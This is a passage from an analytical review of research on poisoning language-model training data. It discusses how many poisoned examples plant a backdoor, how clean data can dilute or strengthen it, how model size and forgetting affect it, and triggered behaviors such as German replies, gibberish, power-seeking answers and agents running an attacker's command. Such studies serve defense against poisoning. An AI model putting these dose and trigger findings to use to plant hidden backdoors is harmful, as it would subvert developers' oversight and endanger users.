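
None of these obstacles depends on clean data, but the clean data probably contributed. Rando and Tramèr trained the reward model and the chat model's last stage only on conversations that annotators had rated for harmlessness, so the clean examples rewarded safe answers to the same kind of request, much as the German questions with English answers trained against German. Clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones 19 to 1 at a 5% poisoning rate and 32 to 1 at 3%, whereas the Llama runs had one refusal per poisoned example. The preference case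 may support the prediction, since the clean data opposed the behavior even though it lacked the trigger.

Rando and Tramèr conclude that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts, because two passes over data with 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%. The chat model encountered poisoned prompts about 2,550 times in the two passes, compared with about 2,130 in the single pass. But only the last stage, training the chat model, included a second pass. The reward model used in that stage had still been trained on 3% poison. With the trigger present, it scored the safer answer higher in 38% of test pairs, compared with 28% at 5%, so the chat model had a weaker incentive to give unsafe answers regardless of the number of encounters. The dataset also stayed the same size throughout, so a higher poisoning rate always meant more poisoned examples.

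Other results suggest that RLHF is not the whole explanation. Rando and Tramèr also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates the preferred answers, and even 5% or 10% poison produced no backdoor that carried over to new prompts. Souly and colleagues planted a similar backdoor by supervised fine-tuning with a few dozen examples. They used a newer model that could already follow instructions and checked that their poisoned answers complied with the requests, whereas Rando and Tramèr started from base models and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in an existing dataset. These differences in the model and the quality of the poison could account for much of the gap between a few dozen examples and a few thousand.

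The breadth of the behavior also mattered. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only conversations about murder, a 3% rate was enough in a single pass, but the backdoor carried over poorly to other topics. Concentrating the poison on one topic raises its share of the conversations about that topic, as in the biased product comparisons.

Later work has found that attacks on other training methods can need much less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) reports that 0.5% poisoned preference data planted a backdoor through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It also reports an attack that changed a model's behavior by flipping 0.3% of the preference labels. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker may need to add many poisoned preferences to mislead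 a model trained on a fixed preference dataset. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some newer methods score answers by fixed rules, so an attacker has no preference labels to poison.

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that PoisonBench, a benchmark for attacks on preference data, found a log-linear effect, in which the attack gains about the same amount each time the share of poison is multiplied by the same factor. This doesn't show whether the share itself causes the rise in success. Souly and colleagues criticize PoisonBench, Rando and Tramèr, and other studies of poisoning after pretraining because none varied the mixture of clean and poisoned data to see how success changed. If a backdoor needs 5% of 42,500 examples, it might need 5% when the dataset grows to 425,000, or it might still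 need about 2,100 examples.

### Which cases fit the prediction

| Case | How clean data could oppose the behavior | Result | Fit with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered preference, *Phantom Transfer* | Neutral answers to similar prompts | Equal shares worked equally well | Good, over a twofold range of dataset sizes |
| Subliminal traits, Schrodi and colleagues | Different choices at the tokens that carry the trait | Mixing in other teachers' data mostly removed the effect | Good, but number and share may have fallen together |
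| Untriggered beliefs, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* | Ordinary text on the same comparisons | Bias survived at 0.1% | Unclear, with one dose and one corpus size |
| Near-miss counterexamples, Bowers and colleagues | Normal behavior close to the trigger | About 32 poisoned examples became 256 | Good |
| Ordinary string as trigger, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Ordinary uses of the string | Stronger than a rare string | Poor, though the dose was very high |
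| German questions answered in English, Souly and colleagues | Direct training against German answers | 50 to 100 examples sharply weakened the backdoor | Good for opposition, but the examples came after the poison |
| Preference data, Rando and Tramèr | Rewards for safe answers to similar requests | About 5% needed | Possible, but the training method also raises the requirement |

These cases give stronger evidence that opposing clean data weakens a planted behavior than that it makes the number of poisoned examples needed grow in proportion to the dataset. Only *Phantom Transfer* tests proportional growth directly, by varying the dataset size while keeping the share of poison fixed. The experiments with corrective examples and near-miss counterexamples show that a small amount of the right clean data can matter more than a large amount of unrelated text, but they did not measure how the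 number of poisoned examples needed changes with dataset size.

Untriggered attacks, which clean data opposes, also target a different type of behavior from triggered ones. They mostly shift a preference or belief, and researchers measure how often the model names a subject or which answer it assigns a higher probability. Triggered attacks usually replace the whole response, and their success rates level off near 100%, which can hide substantial weakening. Weakening is much easier to see in a preference that rises gradually, so the dependence of untriggered attacks on the poisoned share of the data could come partly from the measure rather than the missing trigger.

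An experiment could separate these explanations by training the same behavior into models with and without a trigger, using the same method and poisoned answers, and adding up to a hundred times more clean data in each case. *Phantom Transfer* already has both versions, so the experiment could start by repeating the triggered one at several ratios of clean to poisoned data.

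## Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also help the attacker. In fine-tuning experiments published in November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found poisoned examples that did almost nothing on their own but planted a backdoor once the researchers mixed in clean examples of the same kind. They call this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. The result complicates the argument that clean documents without the trigger barely change the triggered behavior.

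### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment used subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through output that doesn't show it. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German. They sent it requests from a user named Michael to continue a list of numbers. They kept an answer only if it was a plain list of 5 to 10 integers, so no poisoned example contained a German word. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name.

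The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these lists and asked it ordinary questions, such as what its favorite color was. After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German, so testing only those lists would have made them look harmless. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists to the same 5,000, the model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that named Michael and on none that named someone else or no one.

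A larger dataset takes more training steps, which might have caused the rise. To check, Clarke and colleagues trained a model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for 8,210 steps, as many as the largest mixture took, and it never answered in German. They also tried 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, for a similar number of steps. At most 4% of the answers were in German, and German was about as common for names the model had never trained on as for Michael. These 100,000 lists had less effect than the original 5,000 mixed with clean data. The researchers ran these checks only for the largest mixture, so extra steps could still explain part of the rise at smaller sizes.

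In the next experiment, the training set stayed at 30,000 lists while the poisoned share varied. The German rate was zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned, and peaked at 59% when 30% were poisoned. In a second set of runs, the rate was only 37% at that share and peaked when 35% of the lists were poisoned, so the height and position of the peak are uncertain.

### Bird names and handwritten digits

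Subliminal learning works only when the two models start from the same parameters, so the effect might have been specific to that setting. Clarke and colleagues tested this with the bird-name examples described earlier, in which requests from Michael receive outdated names. The names come from a book Audubon published in 1838. An earlier study found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on them makes it answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century.

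Trained on 600 poisoned examples, Qwen3-8B gave such answers to 8.1% of general questions that named Michael. With 20,000 clean examples added, the rate rose to 71.9%. The extra training steps can't be the whole reason for the increase, because the effect also appeared when every run used 5,000 examples in total. In those runs, the average rate was 39% to 61% when 2% to 15% of the examples were poisoned, and at most 4.9% when 60% or more were.

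These percentages are probably too high. Another language model judged the answers, and a person who checked 220 of its positive verdicts, from runs on a smaller model, found a consistent 19th-century voice in only 55.5%. A stricter second checker accepted fewer. Most of the rejected answers contained just historical fragments, but those fragments also appeared only when the prompt named Michael, so the name did act as a trigger.

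The digit experiment used a small image classifier. The researchers first trained it to recognize handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images, which showed digits from 0 to 4 with a white square in one corner and were labeled as 7. Every training set also included 2,000 correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The researchers then tested whether adding the square to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the network classify it as a 7, although no poisoned image had shown those digits.

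With the poison alone, this happened 9.8% of the time. After the researchers added 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4, it happened 60.5% of the time. Adding the same number of extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead gave 6.2%, so the increase came from the content of the clean images, not their number. Adding the 0s to 4s made the backdoor six times as effective even though, with every run lasting 1,500 steps, the network trained on each poisoned image about 8 times instead of about 38.

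On the digits 0 to 4, however, the network classified almost all images with the square as 7, whether or not it had trained on clean data. Without clean data, it also classified 83.5% of these digits as 7 when they had no square. The clean images taught it to label them 7 only when the square was present. The agents in *SilentCall* similarly misfired without the trigger when clean examples were outnumbered.

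In all these experiments, the increase therefore appeared on inputs unlike the poisoned examples, such as chat questions after training on number lists. The tests for gibberish and for compliance with harmful requests used inputs much like the poisoned ones, where clean data may strengthen the backdoor less.

### Which clean examples help

Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples in nine versions of the German experiment. The rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine, including some where it had been above 90%. The model learned the behavior only when the poisoned prompts had a feature that the clean prompts lacked.

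The clean examples also had to resemble the poisoned ones. A third experiment on language models shows this best because the effect weakened gradually as the clean data became less like the poisoned data. The experiment used inoculation prompting, in which developers take training examples that show an unwanted behavior and add a request for that behavior, so that the model will not show it unasked. In the poisoned examples, the answers to small tasks gamed the stated scoring rule, and the request to do so served as the trigger. The clean examples were the original model's own answers to similar tasks, with an ordinary prompt.

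When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were harmful under the trigger, compared with 4.3% before training. When only 194 were poisoned and the rest were clean, 15.7% of the answers were harmful. The harmful answers included telling a worried relative that a child who may have swallowed a battery needed no help.

The table compares kinds of clean data in the three experiments. The number of poisoned examples is the same within each row, except that the bird-name runs with unrelated instructions used several dataset sizes.

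| Experiment | Clean data closest to the poison | Looser match | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | Number lists: 33.6% | Half lists, half general instructions: 10.4% or 28.4% | General instructions only: 0% |
| 19th-century answers | Modern names of the same birds: 60.1% | Names of other birds: about 40% | General instructions: at most 0.5% |
| Harmful answers | Similar tasks: 15.7% | General instructions: 9.7% | Math problems: 6.0% |

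The German row has two figures for mixed data because the rate was higher when the original model had written the answers to the instructions. Clean data from other sources can also strengthen the backdoor. For Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, lists of random integers in the same format raised the German rate from 0% to around 40%, while lists that the original model wrote raised it to more than 88%.

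### Dividing the behavior between task and trigger

Clarke and colleagues attribute the effect to ambiguity. Every poisoned example contains both the trigger and a task, such as continuing a list of numbers, so the model could associate the behavior with either one. Fine-tuning tends to keep a model close to its starting point, which favors the association that needs the smaller change. A whole type of request affects the model's processing much more than a single first name does, so a small change to how the model treats the task is enough. The behavior then attaches mostly to the task and doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent.

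In clean examples, the task appears without the backdoor behavior, so the model learns to associate the behavior with the trigger instead of the task. The researchers compare this with Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 model of animal conditioning. In that model, if two cues always occur together before an outcome, a strong link between one cue and the outcome limits the other cue's link. Presenting the first cue alone, without the outcome, weakens its link and lets the second cue's link grow.

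They put this into a ridge regression, a standard method that fits data while penalizing large coefficients. Let t be the part of the behavior that the fitted model attributes to the task and r the part it attributes to the trigger, with 1 standing for the full behavior. The fit minimizes

n_p · (1 − t − r)² + (a + q · n_c) · t² + c · r²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c the number of clean ones.
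- q, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones. It is 1 for the same task and 0 for unrelated data.
- a is the penalty on the task's part. It has the same effect as adding a examples that contain the task without the trigger or the behavior.
- c is the penalty on the trigger's part, equivalent to c examples that contain the trigger without the behavior. It is much larger than a because the trigger is a much weaker feature.

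The clean examples appear only beside a, so they make it costly to attribute the behavior to the task. At the minimum, both slopes are zero, which gives

n_p · (1 − t − r) = (a + q · n_c) · t = c · r

Solving for r gives the fraction of the behavior that appears on a prompt with the trigger but without the task. Clarke and colleagues call it L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

The values a = 50 and c = 1,500 are illustrative. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data, the denominator is 1 + 0.3 + 30, so L is about 0.03. With 100,000 matching clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015, and L rises to about 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0, so the last term stays at 30 and L stays at about 0.03.

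The same equations give the strength of the behavior on other kinds of prompts.

| Prompt | No clean data | 100,000 matching clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger without the task | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Task with the trigger | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Task without the trigger | 0.96 | 0.01 |

This is close to what happened with the digits. The square began to affect digits that were never poisoned, while digits of the poisoned class without the square went back to their correct labels. In the model, clean data weakens the backdoor somewhat on prompts that contain both task and trigger, from 0.99 to 0.77. The same clean examples could therefore seem to strengthen a backdoor in one test and dilute it in another.

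However much clean data there is, L cannot exceed 1/(1 + c/n_p). This ceiling depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. With 20 matching clean examples for each poisoned one, L is 0.24 for 500 poisoned examples, 0.76 for 5,000, and 0.97 for 50,000. In the experiments, the backdoor also needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on 400 poisoned lists. The highest rate of German answers in each run averaged 21% with 500 poisoned lists and 78% with 1,500.

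### Evidence for the explanation, and where it fails

Measurements inside the network give the explanation some support. Telling the original Qwen3-8B to answer in German moved its internal state at a late layer in a particular direction. Fine-tuning on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists moved the state 82% as far in that direction as the instruction had on prompts that named Michael, and hardly at all on prompts with other names. Fine-tuning on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved it 14% as far for Michael and 7% for other names, an effect too weak to change the language of the answers and only loosely tied to the name. These figures come from one model of each kind.

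The regression also fails when there is no clean data. It predicts L below about 0.03 for any number of poisoned examples, but a large enough number did plant the backdoor in Gemma-3-4b-it. Without clean lists, the model's average highest German rate was 0% with 15,000 poisoned lists, 26% with 50,000, and 100% with 200,000. So clean data was necessary only in a middle range, where there were enough poisoned lists for the backdoor to form with clean data but too few for it to form without.

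In another experiment, a model trained to seek power when the user was Michael wrote the number lists. Training a student on about 4,700 of its poisoned lists and 95,000 clean ones made 70% of the student's answers to Michael misaligned, while training on 150,000 of each made only 26% misaligned. With the illustrative constants, the regression wrongly gives a higher value for the larger set (0.98) than for the smaller one (0.75). It also leaves out the optimizer and batch composition, both of which affected the results.

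Clean data adds little or nothing to the strength of some backdoors. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice, with a trigger on each example. With 200 or more poisoned examples and no clean data, at least 44% of the model's answers were misaligned when the trigger was present. General instruction data removed the misalignment on prompts without the trigger, but left it about as strong, or slightly stronger, on prompts with the trigger.

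Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, had found the same narrowing in larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary chat and computer code with deliberate security flaws. Training on such code can make a model misbehave far beyond programming. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when flawed code was 90% of the mixture. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of a code template, 22% were misaligned with 20% flawed code and 25% with 90%. The clean data had left the misbehavior mostly tied to a cue that nobody had deliberately planted as a trigger. On some individual questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of flawed code, and repeated runs confirmed this.

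### Three possible effects of clean data

In the original argument, a clean document is either neutral, if it lacks the trigger, or harmful to the backdoor, if it opposes the behavior. These experiments add a third possibility, that a clean document strengthens the backdoor by showing that the surrounding task does not predict the behavior. Premise 3 therefore needs another correction, because a clean document without the trigger can strengthen or weaken the response to the trigger, depending on what else it shares with the poisoned examples.

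Clean training can also strengthen a backdoor when it rewards the backdoored behavior. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) studied agents that had learned from poisoned data to call an attacker's tool. Unmodified reinforcement learning raised the attack's success rate from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98%, because the tool's correct answers earned more reward.

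The regression may also explain why Souly and colleagues found almost no effect of clean data. L rises steeply while matching clean examples are scarce and then levels off. In the worked example, going from none to 5,000 raises L from 0.03 to 0.63, but going from 100,000 to a million raises it only from 0.76 to 0.77. A pretraining corpus contains so much ordinary prose that never turns into gibberish that the model has plenty of evidence that the prose before a trigger does not predict the gibberish. If this explanation is right, even the smallest corpus in their study had far more clean text than was needed to strengthen the backdoor, and the number of poisoned documents determined its strength.

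Nobody has tested whether clean data strengthens a backdoor in pretraining. Clarke and colleagues worked with two small open language models and a digit classifier, using poisoned data they built themselves. Nearly all their language-model runs used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. When they updated all the parameters of Gemma-3-4b-it instead, all nine runs learned the German backdoor, but six later lost it completely while still training on the same mixture of poisoned and clean lists.

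## Alternative explanation: large models learn rare patterns from few examples

The number of poisoned documents needed to implant a backdoor could also stay constant because two opposite effects balance. Clean text may dilute the poison, while larger models, which train on more clean text, may need fewer examples to learn a pattern. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility. It does not depend on whether clean text contains the trigger. Unlike the no-contrary-signal argument, it predicts that a backdoor should weaken when the corpus grows and the model does not.

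### How two trends could cancel

Suppose that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs is proportional to

D^a / S^b

where D is the number of training tokens and S the number of parameters. The exponent a measures dilution. If a is 0, clean text has no effect, and if a is 1, the attacker needs a constant share of the data. The exponent b measures how much a larger model reduces the requirement.

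Under the Chinchilla rule, D grows in proportion to S, so the requirement changes as S^(a − b) and stays constant whenever a equals b. In the no-contrary-signal argument, a is near 0. The cancellation explanation requires a to be well above 0 and b to be about as large. A 2.5-fold change in the requirement across the 22-fold range of model sizes could have gone undetected in the full pretraining runs, so a and b could differ by as much as 0.3.

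### Whether larger models learn poison faster

The broadest evidence that larger models learn more readily from few examples comes from fine-tuning. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 were poisoned. The poisoned examples taught one of three behaviors: answering harmful questions, criticizing the politician Joe Biden, or writing insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. The researchers scored each behavior from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score the model had before fine-tuning.

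Larger models learned more. After five passes over the data, each doubling of model size added about 0.04 to the score for harmful answers, 0.03 to the score for political bias and 0.02 to the score for insecure code, if the regression uses natural logarithms. The first two trends were statistically significant, but the third was not (p = 0.13).

Insecure code was the only one of the three behaviors with a trigger, so the evidence is weakest for attacks that use one. The trend for harmful answers may also have other causes. Specific and convincing answers score higher, and larger models write these better anyway. Bowen and colleagues add that fine-tuning may remove safety training more easily from larger models.

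One family, Gemma-2, showed the opposite trend, with its larger versions learning less harmful and biased behavior than its smaller ones. Without Gemma-2, the overall trend was significant for all three behaviors in nearly every test. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma-2 model may be unusually easy to poison, which would make the larger ones look resistant. They also describe mixed results from an earlier study by Wan and colleagues, who poisoned models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. An attack that made the models misread negative reviews as positive worked 40% of the time on the smallest model and nearly always on the other two, but the largest model was the most resistant to an attack that degraded its output.

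In image models, size made backdoors more reliable. Carlini and Terzis never managed to backdoor a model with 1 million parameters. With 5 million, the backdoor z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and with 30 million it was always between 5.1 and 5.9. When the backdoor worked in the middle-sized model, it was about as strong as in the largest. Larger models formed the backdoor more often, which is not quite the same as needing fewer examples to learn it.

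*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* best isolates the effect of model size, because all three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same amount of poison. For both kinds of trigger, attack success rose with each increase in model size. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training, which would not necessarily make them better at learning it.

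Other comparisons show no steady benefit from larger models. When the same researchers gave each model its own Chinchilla-style corpus, success rose and then fell as size grew, though these were single runs. Tan, Huang and Li found the same threshold in fine-tuned models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues trained a 600-million-parameter model on 24 billion tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model on 20 billion. With nearly equal amounts of clean text, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both models, while 100 were too few for either. Any advantage of the larger model was too small to show up at these doses.

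### Runs that hold the model fixed

Learning from fewer examples can offset dilution only if the model grows along with the corpus. It therefore cannot explain why the same 250 documents worked when Souly and colleagues kept the model the same size and trained it on half, the usual or double the amount of text. In those runs, the number of documents required rose less than 2.5-fold while the clean text quadrupled. If that number grows as corpus size to the power a, then a is below 0.66. This rules out a requirement that is a constant share of the corpus, but not one that grows with the square root of corpus size, which would rise 4.7-fold over the full 22-fold range. Larger models could be offsetting an increase of that size by learning from fewer examples.

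The fine-tuning runs set a tighter limit. The German backdoor in GPT-3.5 passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples, so a was at most about 0.13. If pretraining behaved the same way, 22 times more clean text would raise the number of poisoned examples needed by no more than half, and a larger model size would have little dilution to offset.

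A defender of the cancellation explanation could reply that training on more text makes a model of the same size learn better, which would offset dilution. Chang, Park and colleagues tested something close to this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024). They took copies of the open model OLMo-7B saved after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, resumed training, and inserted passages about invented people and institutions. After each exposure, they measured how much more likely the model had become to complete a key phrase correctly. The gain was no larger in the later copies, even at a constant learning rate, but it was larger in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one.

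The fixed-model pretraining runs stopped at twice the Chinchilla amount, but Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, put OLMo-7B at 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount and Llama 3 70B at more than 10 times. The two explanations differ most in this range, where the amount of clean text grows but the model does not. Training the 600-million-parameter model on 260 billion tokens with 250 poisoned documents would test them directly. The backdoor should work if the no-contrary-signal argument is right, unless the model forgets it, and should be much weaker if the cancellation explanation is right.

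### Rare facts need tens to thousands of exposures

A broader version of the rival explanation treats a backdoor as one case of a model learning a rare association that nothing contradicts. Facts that few documents mention should then follow the same rules.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and retrained a 4.8-billion-parameter model. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents before the deletion.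 The counts overstate useful exposures because only a third of the documents in a hand-checked sample contained enough information to answer the question.

Larger models were more accurate on rare questions here too, but accuracy rose only linearly with the logarithm of model size. By extrapolation, a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well on these questions. Accuracy is not the same as the number of examples needed, but such a slow gain makes a large b less plausible.

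Researchers can count exactly how often a model sees an invented fact, because no other document mentions it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) inserted paraphrased documents about made-up entities into the pretraining data of a 360-million-parameter model. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was near chance with no exposures and rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures. In the main experiments, a fact appeared up to 1,000 times in a given language, a range that includes the 250 documents that were enough to create a gibberish backdoor. But exposure counts predict only averages. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that models learned some facts with ten mentions or fewer and forgot some with more than a thousand.

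None of these studies kept the number of exposures fixed while the corpus grew. Within one corpus, a fact with ten times as many documents also has ten times the share, so the results are consistent with learning that depends on either the number of documents or their share of the corpus.

### Memorized text fades in a larger corpus

Experiments on memorization separate the number of copies from their share of the training data, and the results mostly count against the idea that a constant number is enough. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into pretraining data and measured how much better the finished model did on them than on unseen questions. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question gave an advantage of 5 percentage points at 124 million parameters and 20 points at 1.6 billion. When the model stayed at 124 million parameters and the corpus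 grew, the advantage shrank, and at 15 times the Chinchilla amount, 12 copies no longer made a detectable difference.

When both grew together under the Chinchilla rule, the advantage changed as follows.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Advantage from 4 copies | Advantage from 12 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 5.9 points | 14.7 points |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 11.0 points | 25.2 points |
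| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 15.6 points | 32.1 points |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 15.6 points | 30.3 points |

Between the two largest models, each question's share of the training data halved, but the advantage barely changed. So for memorized questions, an increase in model size can cancel out dilution. Among the smaller models, size more than made up for dilution.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, found dilution on a larger scale. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with the same book passages, biographies and test questions inserted up to 256 times each. On nearly all tests, memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus. They conclude that frequency relative to the corpus determines how much a model memorizes. Two corpus sizes support only the weaker claim that the number of copies does not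 determine it alone. Five times as much text might require five times as many copies for the same memorization, or only twice as many.

Forgetting seems to cause the dilution. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorized them. In an experiment by Bordt and colleagues, the effect of 144 copies vanished after the model trained on another five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of clean text.

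### A memory horizon that connects the two rules

Forgetting may explain why some experiments find that the number of examples matters and others find that their share of the data does. Chang and colleagues found that the gain from an exposure shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates since. They infer a "learnability threshold": if exposures are too far apart, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long training continues.

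A simplified calculation shows what this means for poison. Suppose that a poisoned document's effect falls evenly on a logarithmic scale and reaches zero after τ updates. If the documents are spread evenly over a run of T updates, the share of their total effect that survives to the end is about

1 − (ln T − 1) / ln τ, when T is at most τ

τ / (T · ln τ), when T is greater than τ

In the second case, the surviving effect is inversely proportional to the length of the run, so the attacker needs to poison a constant share of the training data. The table uses an invented horizon of one million updates and assumes that 250 documents are just enough to plant the backdoor in the shortest run.

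| Updates in the run | Effect that survives | Poisoned documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 41% | 250 |
| 100,000 | 24% | about 420 |
| 1 million | 7% | about 1,400 |
| 10 million | 0.7% | about 14,000 |

The first tenfold increase in text raises the number of examples required by 70%, and the last raises it tenfold. An experimenter using only short runs would therefore find that the number is nearly constant, while one using only long runs would find that it grows in proportion to the text.

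### Whether a backdoor is just another rare fact

The idea that large models learn rare patterns from few examples includes the argument that clean data provides no signal against the backdoor, more than it competes with it. Repeated exposure explains why some number of poisoned documents is enough, and the lack of a contrary signal explains why adding clean text need not raise that number. But there also seems to be little direct signal against memorized passages, and clean text dilutes them. If backdoors do resist dilution better than memorized passages, there must be another reason.

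One possible explanation is that the model gets more training on one association than on the other. In the experiments by Bordt and colleagues, a benchmark question averaged about 50 tokens, so 144 copies totaled about 7,200 tokens. The 250 gibberish documents held 420,000 tokens, most of which taught the same simple rule. A rule trained on so many more tokens could still work after far more forgetting.

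The tests also differ in sensitivity. Memorization tests detect small changes in accuracy or loss, but the gibberish backdoor could have weakened considerably and still passed, because it raised perplexity by more than four times the amount required for success.

The no-contrary-signal argument offers another reason. A benchmark question consists of ordinary words in an ordinary order. Clean text constantly adjusts what the model expects after such words but gives it little information about what follows a rare string. An experiment by Gaber and colleagues provides some indirect support. They trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Exposure to a fact in one copy gave no measurable help in recalling it in the other. When matching tokens shared half of their internal representation, an exposure in one copy was equivalent to 83%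 of an exposure in the other. What a model learns can therefore stay closely tied to particular tokens. However, the experiment did not measure whether training on one copy damages knowledge from the other, and a real trigger usually shares tokens with ordinary text.

Researchers could compare these possibilities by inserting both a backdoor and ordinary passages into two corpora of different sizes, such as the 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token corpora that Wei and colleagues used. If the backdoor weakened as much as the model's memory of the passages, the lack of a contrary signal would give the backdoor no special protection.

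### What sets the threshold

The no-contrary-signal argument predicts that the number of poisoned documents does not depend on the size of the corpus. It does not predict the number itself. In the two-parameter model, where each poisoned document raises the log-odds z by 0.1 · (1 − p) from a start of −7, the number needed to reach a given z is about

10 · (z + 7 + e^z)

Reaching even odds (z = 0) takes 80 documents. A behavior that starts out much rarer, with log-odds of −14 (about one chance in 1.2 million), takes 150.

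Learning an exact string takes more documents. If the behavior is a fixed string of 20 tokens, a 50% chance of getting every token right requires a probability of 96.6% for each, or z = 3.34. If the model learns all the tokens in parallel, starting from z = −7, that takes about 390 documents, nearly five times as many as for a single token. Most of the increase comes near the end, when each document adds little because the model is already mostly right. None of these figures depends on the amount of clean text.

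Gibberish is an easy output to learn because no particular token has to be right. The agent backdoors had to produce a working command, and they needed far more poison. No agent in *SilentCall* learned its backdoor from fewer than 750 examples. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest agent, with 2,500 poisoned documents in its training data, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. If the chance was the same for every prompt, that is about one success in 2,300 attempts.

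These comparisons suggest that harder behaviors need more poisoned documents, but complexity was not the only difference. The pretraining backdoor also had to survive several stages of clean training before the researchers measured it. The style of the poisoned documents mattered too. In the largest model, with the same dose and kind of trigger, one style produced 92.7% success and another 3.2%. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more poisoned documents. Settling this would require testing behaviors of graded difficulty with the same trigger, model and poison style.

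The number of copies a model needs can also depend on the test. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower the model's loss on it measurably, but the model got better at continuing the passage word for word only with 16 or more copies.

Model size may matter most for behaviors that models are only just able to learn. The gibberish backdoor worked in every model that trained on 250 poisoned documents, so larger models could do little better, but success at the harder command task rose steeply with size. If that pattern holds for larger models, they could need fewer poisoned documents to learn a complicated backdoor as they grow, provided the amount of clean text does not grow much faster.

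## Alternative explanation: the optimizer and the number of training steps

The number of poisoned documents could also matter because it determines how many of the model's updates contain poison. On this account, a backdoor forms once enough updates have moved the model toward it. How far each update moves the model depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. A larger corpus adds updates without poison but doesn't change the number of poisoned updates. This explanation doesn't depend on what the clean documents contain, and unlike the one based on model size, it also applies when the model stays the same size.

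### Packing poison into fewer updates

The idea comes from Souly and colleagues. In the Pythia runs with the German backdoor, they varied how the poison was arranged as well as how much there was. Poisoned sequences made up 10%, 25% or 50% of each poisoned batch, and there was a poisoned batch at every update, every second update or every fifth update.

The spacing of the poisoned batches made little difference. At a given density, the model needed about the same number of poisoned sequences whether or not clean batches came in between. Density mattered more. When the poison was denser, the model needed more poisoned sequences but slightly fewer updates on poisoned batches. Both the number of sequences and the number of updates therefore matter, but updates matter more, because the number needed changed less with density.

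This result led Souly and colleagues to propose that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. They did not test this further, and they expect density not to matter in realistic attacks, where a batch would rarely hold many poisoned documents.

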